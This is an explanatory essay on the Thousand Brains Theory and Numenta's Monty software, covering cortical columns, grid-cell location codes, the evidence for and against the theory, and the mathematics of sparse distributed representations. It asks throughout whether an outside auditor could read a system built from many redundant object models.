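# The Thousand Brains Theory and Monty: can an auditor read many redundant models in sparse codes?

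## What is the Thousand Brains Theory, and what would it mean to read such a system?

The Thousand Brains Theory is a theory of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain that handles perception, movement and thought. According to the theory, the neocortex consists of many similar units, called cortical columns, that each learn models of whole objects on their own. One brain would therefore hold hundreds or thousands of models of a familiar object such as a coffee mug, and the columns that hold them would use a kind of vote to settle what the person is seeing or touching. Jeff Hawkins and colleagues at the company Numenta developed the theory. Numenta released the first implementation, open-source software called Monty, in 2024.

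An auditor is a person or tool that inspects a system from outside to find out what it has learned, what it infers and what it is about to do. It is unclear whether a thousand models of a mug are easier or harder for an auditor to read than one.

### Mountcastle's proposal

The theory starts from an older idea about the uniformity of the cortex. In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered microelectrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that receives signals from the skin and joints. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes what he found. When the electrode went in nearly perpendicular to the surface, the cells along its path all responded best to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or the rotation of a joint, at almost the same spot on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the spot shifted gradually. Mountcastle inferred that the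 cells form vertical groups at most half a millimetre wide. The idea met so much scepticism that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper.

In 1978 Mountcastle went much further and proposed that columns are the processing modules of the entire neocortex, and that they all perform the same operation on their input. On this view there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". A region deals with movement, vision or touch because of its connections, and its internal circuitry is the same as anywhere else. Part of the evidence was that small cylinders of tissue contained about 110 neurons almost everywhere anatomists counted them.

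Haueis points out that most neuroscientists today would dispute the proposal in this form. Fifty years after the column was discovered, the vision researchers Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and concluded that the column may have no function. There is also no universally accepted definition of a column. Mountcastle was more cautious in his later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), than in the 1978 proposal. He allowed that modules differ between large divisions of the cortex in cell types, connections and mode of processing, and claimed a basic similarity of design only within each division.

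*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025), the newest statement of the theory, describes a cortical column as a patch of neocortex about 300–600 micrometres wide that runs through all the layers. Its neurons respond to input from the same small patch of skin, retina or other sense organ. The column's border is partly a matter of convention. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) put the size at about one square millimetre and called the column "a convenience of nomenclature" rather than a physically separate thing.

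### Three claims, and a hand on a mug

In the more common account of the cortex, perception is a chain of steps. A first region detects simple features, the next combines them into more complex ones, and cells that respond to complete objects appear only several levels up. The Thousand Brains Theory makes three claims that differ from this account. A thought experiment in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) helps explain all three. Someone reaches into a black box and has to identify the object inside, a coffee mug, by touch.

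A person using one fingertip can rarely recognise the mug from a single touch, but usually can after moving the finger and touching it in a few more places. According to the theory, although the fingertip only covers a small part of the mug at a time, the column receiving its input learns the whole mug by combining what the finger feels with how the finger has moved. The same applies to a column that receives input from a small patch of the retina as the eyes move.

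To combine touches in this way, the column needs a record of where on the mug each one took place. The theory therefore holds that columns store objects in *reference frames*, which are coordinate systems fixed to the object, so the handle keeps the same coordinates when someone turns or moves the mug. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui compare this to a computer-aided design file, which also describes an object as a set of features at locations. The column tracks the finger by path integration, which means that it updates its estimate of the finger's location by adding up movements, as a person in a dark room might count steps from the door.

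To predict what the finger will feel next, the column needs a *pose*, which is a location together with an orientation. A fingertip can touch the same point on the mug's rim while lying along the rim or across it, and the sensations will differ. Hawkins and colleagues predicted in 2019 that every column represents orientation as well as location, but acknowledged that nobody knew how the cortex does this.

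The third claim is about why using more fingers helps. A person needs fewer movements with two fingers than with one, and with all five a single grasp is often enough. Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2017 that this is because columns exchange information about which objects are still possible. Suppose the index finger touches a curved wall, which fits a mug or a jar, and the thumb touches a handle, which fits a mug or a jug. Neither finger's column can identify the object from its own input, but only the mug fits both inputs, and connections between the columns let both settle on it. The theory calls this *voting*. It also works across the senses, so a column for touch and a column for vision can help each other identify the same object.

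The brain therefore has no master copy of the mug. No single model contains both what the mug looks like and what it feels like. In the 2019 paper, Hawkins and colleagues introduced the name "Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence" and estimated that the brain has hundreds, probably thousands, of models of each object.

These models differ because each column learns from its own part of the sensory surface, so a fingertip's model of the mug cannot include its colour. Columns also differ in the sizes of object they can recognise. In the theory's example of printed letters, only the first visual region recognises the smallest ones, because the direct input to the second region is too coarse. Both regions recognise larger letters, and still larger ones may be too big for the first region and fit only the second. A column can learn a large but limited number of objects, and not every column can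 learn every object. For an auditor, "a thousand models of a mug" therefore means a thousand partial, overlapping descriptions with gaps in different places.

### From *On Intelligence* to Monty

Hawkins set out an early version of these ideas in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. The book adopted Mountcastle's proposal and argued that the common operation of the cortex is prediction. On this view, the cortex stores sequences of patterns and constantly anticipates what will come next. Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work on this theory. The company turned it into hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a family of sequence-learning algorithms that users have mostly applied to detecting anomalies in streams of data. From its second generation on, HTM used sparse distributed representations, long strings of bits with only a small share switched on.

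This form of HTM dealt with inputs that change on their own over time. The October 2017 paper extended it to inputs that change because the sensor moves, by adding a location signal to each column. The January 2019 paper proposed that this signal might come from neurons similar to the grid cells that track an animal's position in a room. Hawkins (2021) presented the theory to general readers in *A Thousand Brains*. The 2025 paper, revised in August 2026, adds an account of how columns represent objects made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo on it. It also proposes that the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, helps convert between the sensor's viewpoint and the model's.

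The software also came from Numenta. In November 2024 the company launched the Thousand Brains Project as an open-source effort, with partial funding from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and released Monty's code under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Monty's counterpart to a column is a *learning module*, a semi-independent unit that can model entire objects. Numenta told members of its older HTM forum that the project's current work differs in many ways from the HTM algorithms, so a result about sparse codes in HTM does not automatically apply to Monty.

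The Thousand Brains Project left Numenta to become an independent non-profit, as announced in AIwire's *Numenta Creates Independent Nonprofit with Thousand Brains Project to Advance AI Research* (7 January 2025). Viviane Clay, who had directed the project at Numenta, became executive director of the non-profit, with a team of seven full-time employees. Hawkins joined its board and kept his seat on Numenta's. Numenta continued with products that make conventional deep learning faster and cheaper, and pledged not to assert its patents against people who use the thousand-brains approach. The Thousand Brains Project gave its supporters practical reasons for the split: a non-profit is safe from a corporate buyer who might shelve the research, and people who invest in Numenta's current technology typically want something different from those who would fund the project.

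### Why read a world model, and what to ask of it

A world model is the part of a system that represents what exists, where it is and how it behaves. In Monty, as in the theory, it consists of the object models that the modules have learned. Monty's source code is public, so anyone can read how a module learns, but the code doesn't show what a particular module has learned, because that depends on the objects it has sensed.

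The general case for looking inside AI systems is that their behaviour is otherwise hard to explain. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that modern generative systems are opaque in a way that ordinary software is not. Tests from outside help, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to test. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on AI alignment, argues more specifically for reading the world model. It argues that with good enough tools, people could see what a very capable AI knows and add or remove concepts. It also suggests that if the whole model follows one consistent format, learning that format might make all of it readable at once.

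The Thousand Brains Theory looks like a promising case for that suggestion, though this is an inference and the essay does not claim it. If every column stores objects in the same way, an auditor who has learned to read one column knows the format of them all. But knowing the format does not reveal which object a column has stored. An auditor may see that a column has stored forty features at forty poses and still not know that they form a mug.

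We can call a system *readable*, with respect to a given question, if an auditor can answer that question correctly with a reasonable amount of effort. A system may be readable for one question but not another, and a method that works on ten modules may be impractical on ten thousand. Four questions cover most of what an auditor would want to know.

The question *What does the system know?* is about stored models. An auditor might ask whether the system has a model of a mug and whether that model includes the handle. One example is enough to show that the knowledge is there, but showing that it is absent is much harder when there are many columns, because the auditor may have to check every one.

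*What does it believe now?* Stored knowledge may stay the same for a long time, while belief changes with each touch. When the system is halfway through exploring the object in the box, some columns may rate the mug as most likely and others the jar, and the auditor has to decide which columns' states count as the system's belief.

To explain why the system acted, the auditor has to trace a movement back to the beliefs and aims behind it. Hawkins and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that every column in the brain appears to have a motor output, so a single movement could involve many columns at once. Hawkins also compares the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a place but gives no reason to go there, and assigns the drives to older parts of the brain. An auditor who understood the world model perfectly would still need to know what sets the system's goals.

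*What changes if a piece of knowledge is removed?* This question is partly a check on the answers to the other three. An auditor who believes that a certain model guides the grasp of the handle can delete that model and see whether the grasp fails. If the grasp still succeeds in a system with many models, the result is ambiguous. The auditor may have misread the model, or may have read it correctly while another column held enough of the same knowledge to take over.

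The same redundancy could help an auditor, who can check two columns' models of the same mug against each other. If a tool misreads one model in ten, and its mistakes on different models are independent, it will misread both models in only one pair in a hundred. But the second reading adds very little if a single flaw in the tool causes the mistakes, or if both columns learned the same wrong thing from the same misleading experience. Disagreement between the models is also hard to interpret, because a fingertip's model and a retina's model should differ even when both are right.

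The copies could also multiply the auditor's work, since a thousand models may take a thousand times as long to read as one. An auditor who reads only a sample has to argue that the rest contain nothing different. Nobody appears to have published an audit of a thousand-brains system that would settle the question, so the evidence has to come from Monty's design documents and from experiments on other kinds of network. Much depends on how alike the models are, which depends on what a single column learns.

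## How does one cortical column learn a whole object, and does the brain do this?

What each column stores determines how alike the thousand models of a mug are. According to the theory, a column links all of an object's features and locations to a single code for that object. Different layers of the cortex, numbered from 1 at the surface to 6, do different parts of this.

### One fingertip, three touches

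Signals from the fingertip pass through the thalamus and arrive mainly in layer 4. Cells in layer 6a, the upper part of layer 6, represent the fingertip's location on the object, and cells in layer 3 represent the object as a whole. Layers 4 and 6a send signals to each other, and layer 4 also sends signals up to layer 3.

Layer 4 has to represent a feature and its location together. In the network that Hawkins and colleagues simulated in 2017, layer 4 consists of *mini-columns*, thin vertical groups of 16 cells that all respond to the same feature. A rounded rim under the finger activates a small set of mini-columns, and a location signal from layer 6a determines which cell in each one fires. The location signal is too weak to make a cell fire alone, but it brings certain cells closer to firing, so they respond to the rim slightly before their neighbours and suppress them. The rim of a mug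 and the rim of a jar therefore activate the same mini-columns but different cells within them.

When the finger first explores a mug, one cell in each active mini-column forms connections with the location cells active at that moment. This is Hebbian learning, in which connections grow between cells that are active together. A small set of layer 3 cells stays active from touch to touch, so it becomes linked to every feature and location on the mug.

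Suppose the column has also learned a jar, which has the same rim and curved wall as the mug but no handle. Now the finger touches the mug in the dark.

1. The finger lands on the rim. No location is active yet in layer 6a, so no cell in layer 4 has a head start and all the cells in the rim's mini-columns fire. They activate every location where the column has learned a rim, one on the mug and one on the jar. Layer 3 now contains the codes for both objects.
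2. The finger slides down the outside. Layer 6a shifts both candidate locations by the same movement, and the new locations prepare layer 4 for a curved wall. The finger feels a curved wall, which fits both objects, so both remain.
3. The finger moves around the side. The mug's location now predicts a handle and the jar's location predicts more wall. The finger meets the handle, only the cells for a handle at that place on the mug fire, and the jar drops out of all three layers.

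From here on, the layer 3 code stays the same while activity in layers 4 and 6a changes with every movement. The order of the touches doesn't matter, because the column has learned an arrangement of features, not a sequence of movements.

In this design, an auditor who wanted to know which object the column has recognised would look at layer 3. After the first touch the correct reading would be "mug or jar", so a tool that always reported a single object would get it wrong. But the layer 3 code is only a label, and an auditor can't recover the mug's shape from it. The column stores what it has learned about the shape in the connections between layers 4 and 6a.

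### How grid cells could encode a place on a mug

In 2017 Hawkins and colleagues gave their network the location signal directly, because they did not know how the cortex would compute it. In *Locations in the Neocortex* (2019), Lewis, Purdy and colleagues proposed an answer based on grid cells. These neurons track an animal's position and lie in the entorhinal cortex, a region closely connected to the hippocampus.

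A single grid cell fires at many spots in a room, and the spots form a regular triangular lattice. A *grid module* is a group of these cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted from one another. Wherever the animal stands, a small cluster of cells in the module is active, and this "bump" of activity moves across the module as the animal moves. When the bump reaches one edge of the module, it reappears at the opposite edge. The activity of one module is therefore consistent with many locations, just as a clock showing three could mean 3 a.m. or 3 p.m.

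Several modules together remove the ambiguity. Suppose a finger moves along a ruler, and one module's activity repeats every 3 centimetres and another's every 4. At the 5-centimetre mark, the first module is 2 centimetres into its cycle and the second is 1 centimetre into its cycle. The first module would be in the same state at 2, 8 and 11 centimetres, but within the first 12 centimetres only the 5-centimetre mark matches the states of both. Lewis and colleagues give the example of ten modules that can each distinguish 25 positions, which makes 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, location codes.

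Path integration is simple in this scheme. Let φᵢ be the position of the bump in module *i*, written as two numbers between 0 and 1, and let *d* be the movement of the finger. Each module then updates itself by the rule

φᵢ ← (φᵢ + Mᵢ*d*) mod 1

The matrix Mᵢ converts the finger's movement into a movement of the bump, using that module's spacing and orientation, and "mod 1" wraps the bump around at the edges. Because the rule only adds up movements, the code for the handle is the same when the finger returns to it by a different route.

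When the column senses a new object, each module starts from a random position. This gives every object its own set of location codes, including codes for places the finger has not touched yet. The movement rule works on all of them without further learning. If the finger's location on the object is still ambiguous, each module has several bumps at once, one for each possible location, and shifts them all together.

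The random start implies that the code for the mug's handle in one column has nothing in common with the code for the same handle in the next column, or with the code for a jug's handle in the same column, so an auditor would need a separate *codebook*, a table of which stored pattern stands for which thing, for every column. The geometry would be easier to recover, since anyone who knows the matrices Mᵢ could work out from two location codes how far apart the two places are. Both points are inferences from the model, which Lewis and colleagues did not design for auditing.

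### What a single simulated column learned

The 2017 network had 2,400 cells in layer 4 and 4,096 in layer 3. Hawkins and colleagues trained it on artificial objects, each with ten features at ten locations. The features came from a common library of 5 to 30, and the objects shared so many of them that one touch could not identify any object.

With up to 100 objects in memory, a single column eventually recognised every one. It needed more touches when it had learned more objects and fewer when the library of features was larger. In one run that Hawkins and colleagues illustrate, the column settled on the right object after 11 touches. The column performed almost as well as an ideal observer, a program that makes perfect use of everything sensed so far. An ideal observer without location information needed many more touches and could not tell some objects apart at all, which supports the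 claim that locations contribute much to recognition.

Recognition stayed perfect up to 400 objects, but accuracy fell somewhere above that number. It fell because each layer 3 cell had formed connections to so many layer 4 cells that patterns from the wrong object began to activate it. The network still had an enormous number of sparse codes available. Adding cells to either layer raised the number of objects it could learn. After 30 touches, noise in up to 20% of the sensory input or 40% of the location input did not affect its accuracy.

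Lewis and colleagues set a harder test, because their network had to compute the location itself. Each object had ten features on a four-by-four grid. The network visited every point once to learn the object, and then had to recognise it from the same points in a random order. It succeeded if it arrived at the exact location code it had used for that point during learning, and if that code was unique to the object.

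They gave the network 100 objects built from only ten different features. An ideal observer can identify nearly any of these objects in three or four touches. A network with ten modules of 1,600 cells did almost as well. With 900 cells per module it needed more touches but always succeeded, and with 729 it often failed however long it explored. The steep decline between the last two sizes suggests that a column near its limit can seem to work well until it has learned a few objects too many.

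The bottleneck also differed from that of the 2017 network. When the finger touches a very common feature, the network activates every location where it has learned that feature. If there are too many, most of the cells in each module are active at once. A layer 4 cell in this model detects a location when 80% of that location's cells are active, so in a crowded module it starts to detect locations that should not be there. Adding modules increased capacity by less and less, but capacity grew in proportion to the number of cells per module and to the number of different features.

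Lewis and colleagues concluded that the network can recognise an object if at least one of its features is rare enough. With ten modules of 100 cells, this meant that the feature occurred at no more than about ten places across everything the network had learned. After sensing that feature, the network could use common features to finish identifying the object. A column might therefore hold a good model of an object that it can no longer recognise from touch, a distinction Lewis and colleagues make themselves. If an auditor tested a column only by showing it objects, a failed test would not prove that the model was absent.

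These results show that the proposed computation works, at least for small artificial objects, but they are weak evidence about the brain. The network was given ready-made features on flat objects, and it could recognise an object only in the orientation in which it had learned it. The model also needs grid modules that can keep several bumps active and move them together. Nobody had reported this in real grid cells, and in the best-known model of how grid cells work, several bumps would collapse into one. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the brain might instead switch rapidly between the candidates.

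Research outside Numenta has addressed one of the gaps. In *Orientation Invariant Sensorimotor Object Recognition Using Cortical Grid Cells*, Roux and van den Heever (2022) added orientation-selective cells to each column, and their network could recognise rotated objects from new sequences of touches.

### Rotated mugs and mugs with logos

The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0 (Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) has its own solution to the problem of rotation. If a reader tilts their head by 20 degrees, the letters fall on the retina at an unfamiliar angle, yet reading is no harder, so something between the retina and the learned models must compensate. The column also has to rotate the movement signal by the same amount, or its estimate of where the eye is looking on the page will be wrong. When a column produces a movement, it specifies the direction relative to the object, and something has to convert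 that into a direction relative to the body.

Hawkins and colleagues propose that the thalamus rotates the incoming signals. Each relay cell in the visual thalamus would receive signals from several neighbouring retinal cells and pass on one at a time, whereas in the textbook view it passes on the signal of a single retinal cell. Cells in layer 6b, at the bottom of the column, would represent the object's current orientation and control which input gets through. If the eye rotated by 60 degrees, each relay cell would switch to the input 60 degrees further round, so the pattern reaching the column would stay the same. The rotation would have to happen separately for each column, since two fingers can touch the same mug at different angles. For outgoing movements, Hawkins and colleagues place the conversion in layer 5 of the column itself.

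Some evidence supports this. Hawkins and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in a tilting chair, in which some cells in V1, the first visual region of the cortex, still responded most to edges at the same orientation in the world when the animal was tilted. They also report that they first deduced that each relay cell needs several inputs, then found a 2015 study by Hammer and colleagues in which relay cells received input from several retinal cells. But relay cells appear to transmit the activity of just one of those inputs, and nobody has shown that they switch between them.

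The second addition concerns objects made of other objects. A person who knows a company's logo and sees it on a mug does not need to learn the logo again. In the theory, a column in a lower region recognises the logo while a column in a higher region, receiving input from the same spot, recognises the mug. The lower column sends its layer 3 code for the logo to layer 4 of the higher column, where it serves as a feature of the mug. A connection from layer 6a of the higher column back to layer 6a of the lower column links each location on the mug to the matching location on the logo.

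The theory links them point by point, although one position, angle and size for the whole logo would be simpler, because some logos have no single angle. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a logo that bends in the middle, which people still learn at a glance. The theory also doesn't rank objects in a fixed order. A logo can appear on a mug, and a picture of a mug can appear in a logo, which is only possible if columns at every level can learn whole objects. The regions therefore form what the paper calls a *heterarchy*, in which they work in parallel and also pass results up and down.

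This is the least developed part of the theory. The paper doesn't propose in detail how the thalamus would calculate the angle between logo and mug, and it offers only a best guess about size. When the paper appeared, nobody had tested the learning of composite objects in a computational model.

If the account is right, an auditor's work becomes harder, because the higher column receives the logo's identity but not its shape. An auditor who read the higher column's complete model would find a mug with an unexplained label at certain points on its side, and would have to trace the label to a lower column to learn what it stands for. The thousand models would then be partly redundant and partly dependent on each other, since two columns that both store the mug could rely on the same lower column for the logo.

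### Does the cortex have columns of this kind?

The anatomy of layers 4 and 6a fits the model well. About 45% of the synapses in layer 4 come from layer 6a, and their effect is weak, as the model requires of a location signal. However, Lewis and colleagues used this anatomy to decide which layer does what, so it can't also be used to test the model. In 2017 Hawkins and colleagues suggested that layers 6a and 5 might contain a second copy of the circuit. They acknowledged that layer 5 cells often fire at the same time as layer 6 cells or slightly before them, whereas the circuit would need them to fire afterwards.

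There is a more basic dispute about the column itself. Horton and Adams concluded in 2005 that the column may have no function. Haueis explains that they relied on ambiguities in the concept, conflicting evidence and comparisons between species. Some animals have a given type of column in a region where others lack it, which is odd if the column is essential to what the region does. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) adds that stained sections of cortex show no boundary between the half-millimetre groups that Mountcastle found. He later adopted the much narrower mini-column as the basic unit, but it had the same problem. In one set of reconstructed neurons from a cat's visual cortex, 90% of the synapses connected with neurons more than 100 micrometres outside the mini-column.

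Subutai Ahmad, a co-author of the 2017 and 2019 papers, answered Horton and Adams's article *The Cortical Column* in a summary that a colleague posted in a Numenta forum thread of the same name. He argues that HTM requires only that cells in the same mini-column respond to similar input and inhibit each other. Dense connections across mini-columns don't count against HTM, because its unit of computation is the layer. But Ahmad also writes that larger columns probably emerge through learning and are not strictly required, which is awkward for the Thousand Brains Theory because the larger column is its basic unit.

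Hawkins and colleagues give a better reply in the 2017 paper, where they say that the theory does not depend on sharp borders or on any particular type of column. It only requires that each patch of cortex models its own part of the sensory surface and receives input from different parts of the world as the sensor moves. This answers the objection about boundaries but does not show that a patch of that size learns whole objects, which is the function the theory assigns to it. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025), a review from outside the project, presents the theory as an attempt to give the column a function after the critique of 2005.

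If the cortex is continuous, the number of models in a brain also depends partly on convention, so nobody could confirm "a thousand" by counting. Monty's modules can be counted because programmers defined their borders. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) say in *The Thousand Brains Project* that the software may depart from the biology wherever an engineering solution works better. If the theory turned out to be wrong about the brain, Monty would therefore be no harder to read, but there would be one less reason to expect that such systems can do what brains do.

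### Grid cells outside the hippocampal region

The theory's central claim is that every column has a reference frame fixed to the object. Hawkins and colleagues base this on the observation that people notice at once when a familiar object feels wrong under a moving finger. To predict the next sensation, the brain must have some record of where the finger will be on the object. Each finger needs its own prediction, so they argue that the location must be calculated where the brain's map of the body is fine enough to distinguish the fingers, which points to columns in the touch regions. The need for a record of location is hard to deny, but the argument about where it is calculated is less secure, since a fine map could receive locations calculated elsewhere in the brain.

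Direct evidence would be cells in the cortex that behave like grid cells. In *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation*, Long and Zhang (2021) looked for such cells in the first cortical region for touch in rats. They recorded from 2,025 cells, mostly in layers 4 to 6, while eight rats searched for food in an arena. Of these cells, 390 met the criteria for some type of spatial cell. Half were place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot. The rest included grid cells and cells that respond to the direction of the head. When they moved a visual landmark by 90 degrees, the firing spots of four place cells they tested rotated with it.

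The finding came two years after the theory predicted grid-like cells throughout the cortex, but it only partly matches that prediction. The cells tracked the rat's position in the arena. According to the theory, a column for touch should track the position of a paw or whisker on an object, which Long and Zhang did not test.

Reviewers have also been cautious about the result. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (2022) calls the data preliminary, notes that the same cells might also respond to what the animal sees or feels, and asks for recordings of them under different stimuli. But it also points out that the spatial firing continued after experimenters trimmed the rats' whiskers or put the rats in darkness, so sensory input alone can't explain it. A 2024 review, *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*,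 states that nobody has recorded grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex in rodents, and does not mention Long and Zhang in that passage. It does accept grid-like responses in two frontal regions of the human brain.

Lewis and colleagues cite a mouse experiment that comes somewhat closer. As a mouse ran along a virtual track, most of the recorded V1 cells encoded its position, even where different parts of the track looked the same. If the track counts as an object and the eye as the sensor, this is what the theory predicts. But the errors in V1's position estimate matched those in the hippocampus. Lewis and colleagues take this to mean both areas use the same movement signals, though V1 could instead be receiving the location from the hippocampus.

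The best match so far is a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, described in the appendix to the 2025 paper. They found grid-like activity in the human parietal cortex that encoded the positions of coloured circles within a larger object. This is a reference frame in the neocortex that is fixed to an object. Researchers don't yet know which layer the activity comes from, or whether other regions do the same.

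Hawkins and colleagues write that there is no conclusive evidence for such reference frames in all columns, or for grid cells in layer 6. They also say their main claims would hold even if the cortex had no grid cells, because columns could track locations in another way. They expect grid cells there mainly because evolution is more likely to reuse a complicated mechanism than to produce a second one. This is reasonable, but it means that the absence of grid cells in the cortex could not refute the theory, even though their presence could help confirm it.

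### Whole objects in the first visual region

In the standard view, the brain recognises objects in a chain of steps, from simple features to whole objects. The theory conflicts with this view most directly about V1. Decades of recordings, starting with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's around 1960, have found cells in V1 that respond to edges at particular angles. Artificial networks trained to recognise images develop a similar progression from simple to complex. This evidence suggests that a column in V1 detects edges and has no model of a mug.

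Hawkins and colleagues reply that experimenters have mostly shown animals simple patterns, which would not reveal a model of an object. They cite several studies in which researchers decoded complex objects from the activity of large groups of cells in early sensory regions. The usual explanation for these results is that higher regions recognise the object and send signals back down.

*Border-ownership cells* are the main evidence against that explanation. Each one responds to an edge in its small part of the visual field, but how it responds depends on which side of the edge the object is on, even though most of the object lies outside that part. In the theory, these are layer 4 cells that each represent an edge at a particular place on an object. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the effect appears in V1 too quickly to be caused by signals from higher regions.

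Zhu, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, recorded from single columns in V1 of two anaesthetised monkeys while showing them black or white squares. Of 621 cells, 133 (21.4%) responded differently depending on which side the square was on. Such cells were present in every group of layers, including the part of layer 4 that receives input from the thalamus. The effect is present where the theory predicts it, and it does not need attention or consciousness, since the monkeys were anaesthetised.

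Other results of the same study fit less well. The effect was stronger when more of the signal flow within the column ran from the upper and lower layers to the input layers. Signals from higher regions and neighbouring columns arrive in those upper and lower layers, so the information about the object may come from outside the column. The experiment can't show which of these two sources it comes from. Neighbouring columns would suit the theory, in which columns help each other to recognise objects, while higher regions would favour the standard view.

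Cells in one column also tended to prefer the same side of an object. *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex* (Franken and Reynolds, 2021) reports the same pattern in V4, a later visual region. The simulated columns of 2017 don't predict this, because they assign cells to features and locations more or less at random. A column should then have about as many cells for the left edge of a square as for the right. The monkeys in the V1 study had also never seen the test images, so the cells' responses suggest a general mechanism for separating objects from their background more than a learned model of a particular object.

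Franken and Reynolds made one observation in the theory's favour, that in V4 the preference appeared first in the deep layers. The location signal should originate in those layers, but they also receive feedback from other regions. Border-ownership cells therefore show that early visual regions take account of whole objects, but not that a single column has learned one.

### Experiments that could decide the question

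Several of the theory's predictions are specific enough for experiments to prove them wrong. Lewis and colleagues predict that suppressing layer 6 will make more cells in layer 4 active, because no location signal will single out one cell in each mini-column. They also predict that layer 4 can drive layer 6 only when the animal meets something unexpected. In the 2017 paper, Hawkins and colleagues predict that layer 3 activity will become sparser as an animal explores a familiar object and rules out alternatives, and that it will then stay stable while the sensor moves.

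The 2025 paper adds predictions that would distinguish the theory from the standard view. When an animal attends to one part of a larger object, the lower of two neighbouring regions should represent the part while the higher one represents the whole. A border-ownership cell should keep responding when a familiar object rotates, even though the edge now lies at a different angle on the retina. Hawkins and colleagues see a hint of this in earlier data from Franken and Reynolds, but those objects were squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

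These experiments are difficult because the animal has to be awake and actively exploring an object it already knows well, while electrodes or microscopes record many cells deep in the cortex. Identifying a grid cell usually takes minutes of recording, but an animal may handle an object for only a few seconds. Grid cells that encode three-dimensional space also lack the regular lattice that researchers normally use to recognise them. Suppressing layer 6 may be the most practical test, because researchers wouldn't have to find a grid cell first.

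## What is a sparse distributed representation, and what does one active bit mean?

The simulated columns represent both features and objects as sparse distributed representations (SDRs). An SDR is a long string of bits, usually thousands. In a model of the cortex, each bit corresponds to a cell and is on when the cell fires. The code is *sparse* because only a few bits are on at a time, and *distributed* because the whole set of active bits identifies what the code stands for.

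An auditor looking at one layer of a column sees a few dozen active cells among thousands. How much the auditor can read from them depends on why those particular cells are active.

### Forty bits out of 2,048

Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, worked out how reliable such codes are. Suppose that an SDR has *n* bits, of which *w* are on. A typical choice in HTM, Numenta's older family of algorithms, is *n* = 2,048 and *w* = 40, so about 2% of the bits are on. The number of different codes is

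C(n, w) = n! / (w! (n − w)!)

which comes to 2.37 × 10⁸⁴. The observable universe has an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a column will not run out of codes.

The *overlap* of two SDRs is the number of bits that are on in both. If the codes are random, each of the 40 active bits in the first has a 40 in 2,048 chance of being on in the second. The average overlap is therefore w²/n, or about 0.8 bits, and most pairs of random codes share one bit or none.

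Since cells are noisy, a system shouldn't insist on a perfect copy. It can accept a match whenever the overlap reaches some threshold θ. The chance that a random code passes by accident is

P(false match) = Σ C(w, b) × C(n − w, w − b) / C(n, w), summed over b from θ to w

The first factor counts the ways to pick *b* shared bits from the stored code, and the second counts the ways to place the remaining bits where the stored code has none. With a threshold of 20, a code can still match when half of its active bits are wrong, yet the chance of a false match under the formula is only about 2.5 in 10²⁶. With a threshold of 10, the chance rises to about one in 700 million.

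Codes with few active bits are much less reliable. For a 1,024-bit code with four bits on and a threshold of two, Ahmad and Hawkins calculate that the chance of a false match is one in 14,587. With 20 bits on and a threshold of ten, the code tolerates the same proportion of noise, but the chance of a false match falls below one in 10¹³.

Part of a code is often enough to identify it. If a detector stores only 20 of the 40 active bits and requires ten of them to match, false matches are still rarer than one in 10¹². In *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016), Ahmad and Hawkins use this to explain how a short stretch of a neuron's dendrite with a few dozen connections could recognise a pattern of activity across thousands of cells. For the same reason, an auditor who records a random half of a column's cells should usually be able to tell its codes apart.

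These figures all assume random, uncorrelated codes. Ahmad and Hawkins acknowledge that correlated codes overlap more often than the formula predicts. They expect the method to tolerate much of this correlation, but leave other distributions to future work. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), which compares ways to produce such codes, points out that a code's quality depends on more than its sparsity, although older theory shows that an associative memory stores the most when a small share of its units is active.

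Pentti Kanerva introduced a forerunner of these ideas, *sparse distributed memory*, in 1988. It stores long binary words, of 1,000 bits for example, at addresses that are also long binary words. No machine could provide a location for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, so the memory has a limited number of locations scattered among them. It adds each new word to every location close enough to the address given for that word. To retrieve the word, it adds up the contents of the nearby locations bit by bit and converts each total to 0 or 1. This works even if some bits of the address are wrong.

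In Kanerva's memory, the locations are sparse, but the words themselves may have as many ones as zeros. Each word is spread over many locations and each location holds the sum of many words, so an auditor could not read anything from a single location. This property also matters for SDRs.

### Several guesses in one code

After the first touch of the rim in the earlier example, the column holds the codes for the mug and the jar in the same cells at once. The *union* of a set of codes has every bit on that is on in any of them. After merging *M* random codes, the chance that a given bit is on is

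q = 1 − (1 − w/n)ᴹ

and the chance that a fresh random code falls wholly inside the union is qʷ. The 2015 paper misprints this last formula, and the 2016 paper has it right. The same mathematics describes Bloom filters, which programmers use to check quickly whether an item belongs to a set.

With 20 codes merged, *q* is 0.326, so about a third of the bits (668) are on. The probability that a new random code matches this union by chance is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, because all 40 of its bits would have to land in that third. A code that was merged into the union always matches it. A column can therefore hold 20 guesses at once with almost no risk of mistaking another guess for one of them.

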